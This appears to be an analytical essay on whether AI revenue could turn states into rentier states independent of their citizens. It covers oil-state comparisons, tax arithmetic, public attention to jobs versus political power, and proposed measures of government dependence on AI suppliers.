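Norway remains one of the world's most democratic countries, even though its government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. Its fund for investing the proceeds is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. When Norway discovered oil, the people deciding what to do with the money already had to answer to voters. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the finance ministry, stresses that the country had by then been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a critical press.

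*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a formal model to explain why it matters whether constraints on a leader exist before the oil money arrives. A leader who was unconstrained beforehand has little incentive to create constraints afterwards, because they would limit his own use of the money. A leader already subject to a parliament and courts would have to remove them before he could use the money freely. This agrees with a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

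If AI income works like oil income, the greatest danger is to people who live under autocrats today, because their rulers would have even less reason to give up power. Citizens of established democracies have more protection. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row, according to Freedom House.

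Another reason not to rely too much on Norway is that oil pays for less than a third of its government, and its citizens still work, pay taxes, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Even Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 75% of state revenue, needs people to guard its palaces. No oil state has tried doing without its people. Oil states show what happens when a government needs less of its citizens' money, but AI might also replace the officials and soldiers.

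### A treasury that loses a fifth of its taxed wages

Tax revenue shows how this dependence could shift. In the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income tax and social contributions have each supplied roughly a quarter of tax revenue in recent years. The example below sets each at 24 out of 100 and treats both as taxes on wages, although some income tax falls on pensions and investments. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, and most of the rest came from taxes on consumption and property.

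Suppose that taxed wages fall by a fifth because AI replaces a fifth of workers, each on average pay. The government loses

$$0.20 \times 48 = 9.6.$$

A government that only wants to balance its budget needs 9.6 from AI companies. If it also wants to replace the displaced workers' take-home pay, it needs 27.4. Taxes take about 35% of the cost of employing an average worker in the OECD, so the 9.6 in lost taxes came from 9.6 ÷ 0.35 = 27.4 in labour costs, of which the workers took home 17.8.

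| Source of revenue | Before | Lost taxes replaced | Lost taxes and pay replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 48.0 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| New taxes on AI companies | 0 | 9.6 | 27.4 |
| Other taxes | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Total | 100.0 | 100.0 | 117.8 |
| Share from AI companies | 0% | 9.6% | 23% |

A fall of a fifth wouldn't create a rentier state by itself, because AI companies would supply less than 10% of revenue and the government would still depend mainly on its people. Compensating the workers would raise their share to 23%, much closer to Norway's share from oil. But compensation would cost as much as employers used to spend on those workers, so a government could hardly afford it unless AI had made the whole economy larger.

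The treasury would also rely on far fewer payers. If three AI companies contributed equally, each would supply 3.2 in the middle column. In a country where 16 million people still had jobs, about 1.3 million of them would have to stop paying tax to withhold as much as one company, and they would have to organise first, whereas a company's board can decide in an afternoon. In the last column, nearly a quarter of the remaining workers would have to stop paying to match one company.

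The company's leverage depends on what it could do. It can't simply refuse to pay a lawful tax, and if the tax falls on local sales, leaving the country means losing its customers there. A foreign company might instead ask its own government for help, as the companies facing Canada's digital services tax did.

An oil monarch usually owns the oil, which gives him an advantage over a government that taxes AI. That government would depend less on its citizens and more on private companies, and it would have to bargain with those companies. Citizens wouldn't gain from the government's weaker position, because the companies would have no particular reason to bargain on their behalf.

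Higher tax rates on the remaining wages would help only up to a point. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP,

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and $\varepsilon$ describes how strongly taxable work shrinks when the rate rises. With $\varepsilon$ at an assumed 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when labour gets 60% of income. It drops to 39% if labour's share falls by a fifth, and to under 10% if labour gets only a tenth. Most governments are well below the first two figures, so a moderate fall would leave them room to raise rates. After a near-total loss of wages, no rate would be high enough.

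Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, favour taxes on consumption for as long as people remain the main consumers. Such taxes would give the government a financial reason to care about what people can afford to buy. But if most people's income came from government payments, a sales tax would only return some of the government's own money.

### Whether votes protect people who don't work

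Votes and courts give people power whether or not they are economically useful. Pensioners mostly don't work and receive more from the state than they pay, yet governments in rich countries are afraid of losing their votes. Migrants make up more than nine in ten of Qatar's workers, and its economy would stop without them, but they have almost no influence over its government. Emerson's definition explains why, since the government can send home any worker who protests and easily recruit another. Economic usefulness gives people power only if they are hard to replace or can collectively refuse to work.

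Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less, even if they continue, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain existing ones, and voters would find the result hard to follow or criticise. People have always had protest and revolt as a last resort, but a government with AI surveillance might predict a protest and stop it before it began.

This reply's argument about protest and force is stronger than its argument about complicated laws. Voters already struggle to follow tax codes and trade agreements, and they still remove governments. But somebody has to carry out an election result. A defeated president leaves office because officials, police and soldiers will take orders from the winner, and court rulings take effect for the same reason. If AI systems did those jobs and obeyed the loser, the election would not change who governs. Pensioners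 have never had to worry about this, because the police and soldiers who would have to enforce an end to voting have parents of their own.

The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters. If a country automated its offices but kept human police, soldiers and election officials, it would have to spend heavily on welfare but would probably still have a working democracy. Automating the security forces first could put a country in political danger even with nearly full employment, and the danger would not show up in wage data.

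### Taxing the owners of AI

If AI produces great wealth, a government could tax its owners and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues support such taxes, but warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. If people live on government payments instead of wages, the government no longer needs their work and gains economic leverage over them. Someone who could lose the household's only income by joining a strike or a protest has much worse alternatives than a worker with several possible employers.

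People's dependence on government payments is a serious worry in an autocracy. It seems less serious in a country where a law sets the payment for everyone, because officials can't easily punish one person by withholding it. State pensions work like this in most democracies. The government could still cut everyone's payment at once, but that would anger a very large number of voters.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would introduce generous payments, since a state that taxed its AI companies to support people who produced nothing might fall behind rivals that didn't. They probably overstate this pressure. OECD governments already collect about a third of GDP in tax and spend much of it on people who will never work again, yet they still compete internationally. A war or an arms race might change that, because pensions would then compete more directly with defence for funding.

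### Where oil and AI differ

Drago and Laine think the curse would be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler eventually has to prepare his people for other work, and extracting it takes at least some workers. AI keeps improving, and combined with robots it might need no human workers.

Other differences make AI income less dangerous. Oil earns large profits because only some places have it, whereas competition could push AI companies' profits close to zero, as Goldstein and Salib expect. Rulers would then have little AI income to rely on, and the benefits would go to whoever used cheap AI, which might include small firms and households. Oil states also sell to foreigners who earn their money elsewhere, but an AI company that put its customers out of work would have to find new ones. Drago and Laine answer that companies, states and very rich people could trade land,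 energy and computing power with each other. That is possible, but it comes late in their scenario, long after most people had lost their incomes and presumably seen what was happening.

AI may never fully replace workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI would keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lost influence. Severe unemployment could cause political upheaval, which could interrupt the investment that AI progress needs. Drago and Laine themselves list obstacles such as regulation, trade unions and the slower development of robots.

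A common form of this objection is that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents might want human teachers while the state had no incentive to pay for schools. That is a good reply if the state already ignores its voters, but it doesn't help show that the state would ignore them. In a working democracy, parents who want schools can vote for them, which gives the state an incentive to pay.

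There is also no obvious point in partial replacement at which citizens lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open question. If a state needed only a tenth of its present workers, those workers might have great leverage, especially if they ran the electricity grid, but they would decide whether to use that leverage for anyone else.

### Owning AI, remaining useful and keeping the guards human

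Broad ownership of AI capital is one popular remedy. A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, or the government could give people the shares directly. If Norway's fund, the largest in existence, paid out 3% of its value a year, each Norwegian would get about $9,000, far less than a wage there. A fund meant to replace most people's pay would have to be several times larger per person.

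Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could, because the dividend depended on the annual budget. Shares that people owned outright would be harder to take away, and voting rights would also give people a little control over the companies. But Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from Beren Millidge that ownership alone may not preserve power during rapid growth. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost influence to entrepreneurs.

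Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful. They want developers to build AI that makes individual workers more productive, and later AI that serves individual users, so that people still have something to offer powerful institutions. They also favour defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, because a disaster would give governments a reason to put all advanced AI under central control. The difficulty with keeping people useful is that they also forecast AI agents that do better work when people don't interrupt them. Once that is true of a job, a firm that keeps a person in it is paying for a worse result, and better software design won't remove the incentive to stop employing that person.

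People also supply the text, research and other information that AI companies use to train their models. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, scientists and ordinary users form organisations to negotiate with these companies over that information, which is Emerson's remedy of joining with others. This would work best for new information that a company can't get elsewhere, such as fresh reporting. It would help people less if their work is already in the training data, and it would be less useful if developers relied mainly on problems with checkable answers to train their models.

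Governments could also limit where AI replaces people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind countries that don't. That is a strong objection to keeping people in charge of factories or missile defences. It is a weaker objection to keeping people in the jobs of policing demonstrations, counting votes and guarding parliament, because a country's rivals gain little if its police are human. Keeping people in those jobs would sacrifice some efficiency but preserve their ability to refuse an order.

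## Why jobs have drawn more attention than political power

In April 2026 Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations trade agency, complained in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* that much of the public debate about AI had been about lost jobs and inequality, although AI's deepest effects might be political. He gave no figures, but opinion polls and economists' public statements seem to support him. Evidence from academic research is more mixed, and in countries that buy their AI from abroad, dependence has become a political issue in its own right.

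### What researchers and institutions write about

Henry Farrell wrote in *AI as Governance*, a 2025 review article, that political scientists had "remarkably little to say" about AI. Farrell had helped develop the theory of chokepoints six years earlier, so political scientists already knew a good deal about how states use economic networks against each other. They had also studied technology companies. In 2020 Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued that companies like Amazon get political power from their customers, who would be angry if a regulator disrupted a service they use every day. But political scientists had not applied such ideas to AI.

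AI's effects on political power have started to draw more attention. *Introduction* (2026), the opening chapter of an American Political Science Association task force report, lists sections on national security, international relations and public administration as well as the labour market. The International Political Science Association's conference track *Politics and Political Science in times of AI* includes platform power and competition over AI infrastructure.

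Economists include power in their research agenda but say less about it in public. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "grand challenges", including income distribution, decision-making power and geoeconomics, but employment doesn't have its own heading. The same three economists helped organise a public statement in 2026, but the only risk it named was large-scale job displacement, according to the text in Forbes (2026).

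Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek edited a volume of sixteen conference papers, which *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* divides into five parts. One part, with four papers, covers labour, distribution and human welfare. None of the papers in the volume is specifically about governments' dealings with AI companies, though some come close. Athey and Morton model countries that import AI from companies with monopoly power. Workers there can lose their jobs and also find that their money buys less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, and the editors comment that control of AI would then become "the central question of political economy".

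*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has five pages on labour markets and no section on concentrated power. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise from the most advanced AI and leaves broader concerns to a United Nations panel, though it is hard to see why labour markets fit that scope better than concentrated power does. Ignorance can't be the reason for the omission, because the writing group included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote about AI-enabled coups, and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. India's technology minister also mentions concentration of power in his foreword as one of the subjects the report reviews.

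The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable "authoritarian capture" and that most countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

Laws and policy documents contain little about power. MIT's *AI Governance Map* sorts the documents in a database called AGORA by the risks they cover. Power centralisation is among the five risks with the fewest documents, while security flaws and privacy are among those with the most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category of the same name and defines it as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. Under that definition, even the documents counted under power centralisation may be about who gets rich from AI and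 contain little about who has the leverage to make a government back down.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) examined how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks. It found that none acknowledged the political risk of economic dependence on AI, although JPMorgan Chase and IBM both mention that AI may displace workers. Companies have an obvious reason not to list their own power as a danger.

In some academic fields, though, neither jobs nor political power is the main topic. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), which counted themes in published research, found that the central keywords were education, ethics and ChatGPT.

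### What pollsters ask

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the share is growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts it at 71% in June 2026, up from 64% two years earlier. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found 70%, up from 56% in April 2025, and Gallup (2026) found 79%. Because these pollsters repeat their questions, newspapers regularly have a new trend to report. Pollsters seem to ask about AI and political power much less often.

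The difference disappeared in a poll that asked about both. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked Americans what AI companies were trying to achieve. The share who said the companies wanted to replace human workers was 78%, and the same share said they wanted more power for themselves. However, this question was about motives, and someone can believe that a company wants power without worrying about it.

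People rarely mention jobs or political power unprompted when they talk about AI. In June, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, only 5% of voters mentioned threats to jobs when describing their view of AI, and none of the published categories was about who controls it. Many gave a general reaction, such as "innovative" or "a bad idea". The polls suggest that the public is about as suspicious of AI companies' power as it is worried about jobs, but that pollsters have asked about that power less often.

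The two worries also overlap. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, a pollster reports that job loss is voters' second-biggest concern about AI, after whether they can trust it. Young people in her focus groups also feared that AI was shifting control from workers to companies and employers. A pollster who asks only about job numbers will record only part of that fear.

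All these polls are American, and people elsewhere came to the subject differently in 2026. In June, a US export order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and ministers in Britain and South Korea had to discuss dependence on AI regardless of any job losses.

### Monthly figures for jobs and none for leverage

The US government publishes employment figures every month, and ADP's payroll records let economists follow workers by age and occupation. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for how much a ministry depends on its AI supplier. Researchers who study political power mostly work without numbers. Singh and Reuel acknowledge the "limited empirical scope" of their framework for relations between states and AI companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a review of how that concentration affects human rights in the European Union, expressly doesn't attempt a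 single quantitative measure.

Research on oil suggests that a topic can draw more attention once researchers have a number to check. Rentier-state theory was well established before 2001, but Michael Ross's statistical test that year gave other researchers results to recalculate and dispute.

A lack of statistics can't be the whole explanation, because other risks get attention without them. Bengio and colleagues spend eight pages on scenarios in which AI escapes human control, three more than on labour markets, although they say current systems can't yet pose that danger. Researchers can at least test a model for warning signs in a laboratory, but they have no similar way to test whether a finance minister is afraid of a supplier.

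Governments and companies also have reasons to keep secret how much they depend on each other for AI. Publishing the unemployment rate leaves nobody worse off, but a ministry that announced it would need two years to replace its AI system could lead its supplier to charge more. The supplier has a similar reason to hide how badly it needs the contract.

### Requests that nobody makes

Leverage also leaves few records, because when it is strongest the weaker side gives way without an open dispute. Suppose there are 100 occasions in a year when a company or government might make a demand. In 80 of them, the other side would lose so much by refusing that it gives way quietly or drops its plan before anyone objects. In the other 20, the two sides are more evenly matched, and the weaker side refuses in five. The public sees only those five disputes, all between fairly equal opponents. A researcher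 who counted only disputes would conclude that leverage is rare and fairly balanced, even though one side had overwhelming leverage in 80 of the 100 cases.

Much of what is known about the Pentagon and Anthropic comes from the lawsuits that followed the company's refusal to accept an "all lawful uses" clause. If Anthropic had accepted the clause in February, the two would have signed a contract, and there would probably be no public estimate of what refusing would have cost.

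Studying why an issue goes undiscussed is difficult but possible. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which depended on one company, U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel hardly needed to campaign against a law, because local politicians expected opposition and avoided the subject. Gary also had a stronger party machine, so its dependence on U.S. Steel may not fully explain the delay. Researchers could apply Crenson's method to AI by comparing states with similar politics but different amounts of AI investment, and looking at when their legislatures first debate a proposal as well as when they pass it.

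This is probably the strongest reason for the gap in research. It explains the gap in public attention less well, because people can suspect a company of wanting power even when there is no record of a threat.

### Victims, remedies and divided fears

A person who has lost a job can tell a reporter about it, and governments already have unemployment benefits and retraining schemes to offer. When a legislature drops a safety rule to please a company, the people harmed may never learn that anyone proposed the rule. MIT suggests that policy documents may cover risks more when legal and technical frameworks for them are available, which would explain why privacy and security receive so much coverage.

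But the best-measured effect of AI on work also has few identifiable victims, because it seems to come from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. "Economic and cultural devaluation", a risk that overlaps with job loss, is also among the least covered in MIT's map. Ready-made policies may therefore explain politicians' speeches and newspaper stories better than they explain the content of AI laws.

Some of the extra attention to jobs may be justified. Young workers' employment has already changed, while the idea that a state could do without its people is a forecast. Most households also depend on wages, so even a small risk to jobs matters to them directly.

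People who fear concentrated power also disagree about whose power to fear. In June 2026, 52% of the voters Fox News polled called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose Big Tech and 58% chose big government. Voters who are more worried about Big Tech may want tougher regulators, whom those more worried about big government may see as the danger. The disagreement divides the parties, as answers to the CBS News poll show.

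| Share of respondents | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to reduce jobs | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| Think AI companies want to replace workers | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Think AI companies want more power | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Doubt that US policy will ensure appropriate use of AI | 80% | 76% | 47% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by only 8 points on whether companies want power, the smallest gap on any of the questions, but by 33 points on whether the government will keep AI use appropriate. They therefore agree more about the problem than about who should solve it. Republicans' greater trust in the government may be due in large part to a Republican being president, and it could fall quickly if a Democrat took office.

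### Between disciplines, and between companies

Explaining why the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude requires some knowledge of software, bargaining and military procurement, and few people are trained in all three. Farrell thinks AI's technical complexity, and arguments over whether it will match or replace human intelligence, may have put political scientists off. In *Can political science contribute to the AI discourse?*, a discussion of Farrell's review, empiricrafting says economists generally treat AI as a production technology. That naturally leads them to ask how it affects output and work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call for social scientists to work with computer scientists.

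Differences between disciplines help explain why research on AI and political power started slowly, but they are a weaker excuse now that political scientists have begun organising task forces and conferences on AI.

Critics also suspect that companies steer researchers away from the subject, and the companies have the means to do so. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each get far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracked. Marciniak summarises a study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer-science conferences, which found that large technology firms and elite universities increased their presence as deep learning spread, while lower-ranked universities became less prominent. Unequal access to computing power was an important reason. He warns that universities relying on a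 company's models or free cloud credits may choose questions that suit the company's infrastructure.

There is little evidence that companies' influence over AI research caused the neglect of political power. In *Real-World Gaps*, only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use, so corporate ownership made little difference. Some research on political power, such as the history of procurement, doesn't require expensive chips. Microsoft also helps fund the research programme behind the economists' volume, but the volume still includes a paper on the harm done by AI monopolies.

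Control over data seems to matter more than funding. Anthropic has published records of how people use Claude, which economists have used to study employment. As far as is publicly known, no AI company publishes how many of a government's essential services run on its models, or what the company asked for when a contract came up for renewal. Scholars tend to study what they have data on, so a company can shape research without suppressing anything.

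### What governments could measure

Switching time is the most direct measure of dependence. A government could move an important service to its backup supplier once a year, as a drill, and record how long it took to reach its old level of performance. The result means most when compared with the warning the government is likely to get. If switching takes $T_s$ days and the warning is $T_n$ days, the service is exposed for

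$$\max(0,\; T_s - T_n)$$

days. The Pentagon gave itself six months and confirmed Claude's removal after 220 days, which makes the gap about 39 days. Had the supplier stopped without warning, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June, the gap would have been the full 220. National audit offices could collect such figures and publish only totals, so that no supplier learned its own customer's weak point.

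Supplier shares in public contracts are easier to find, but they can mislead. Suppose a ministry buys equal amounts of AI from four companies, three American and one French. Its concentration index is 2,500 if one counts companies. Counting home states instead gives

$$75^2 + 25^2 = 6{,}250,$$

which is closer to the risk from an American export order. Contracts also tend to name the main contractor and not the model inside the product. A list of the Pentagon's suppliers could have shown Palantir without revealing that analysts in Maven were relying on Claude.

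The Digital Dependence Index, which Maximilian Mayer and Yen-Chi Lu developed at the University of Bonn, scores how far countries rely on foreign hardware, software and intellectual property. It is useful for comparing countries, but it covers digital technology in general and doesn't show how quickly a country could replace a particular AI supplier.

The United Nations panel cites an estimate that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. These two shares alone give a concentration index of 5,850, more than three times the threshold American authorities use for a highly concentrated market. The index covers only who could supply AI, so it can't show whether losing that supply would affect a particular hospital in Kenya or Portugal.

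Tax records could show whether a government is coming to depend on a few companies for revenue. The OECD already publishes revenue by type of tax, which would reveal a fall in the share that comes from wages, but not who made up the difference. Ireland's tax authority reports the share of corporation tax paid by the ten largest payers, which in recent years has usually been more than half. Other governments could publish the same figure for all taxes combined, without naming the companies.

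Concessions after threats are the hardest to count. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, could serve as a model. It covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that never led to sanctions, which many earlier lists left out. A similar list for AI could record what each side demanded, what it threatened and what changed afterwards. Canada's digital services tax would be easy to record, because the threat came on a Friday and Canada withdrew the tax that Sunday. New York's AI safety law would be harder, because its ban on risky models was dropped during negotiations, with no public threat to explain the change. Researchers could find some of these cases by comparing successive drafts of a bill with the dates of officials' meetings with companies, in places that publish both.
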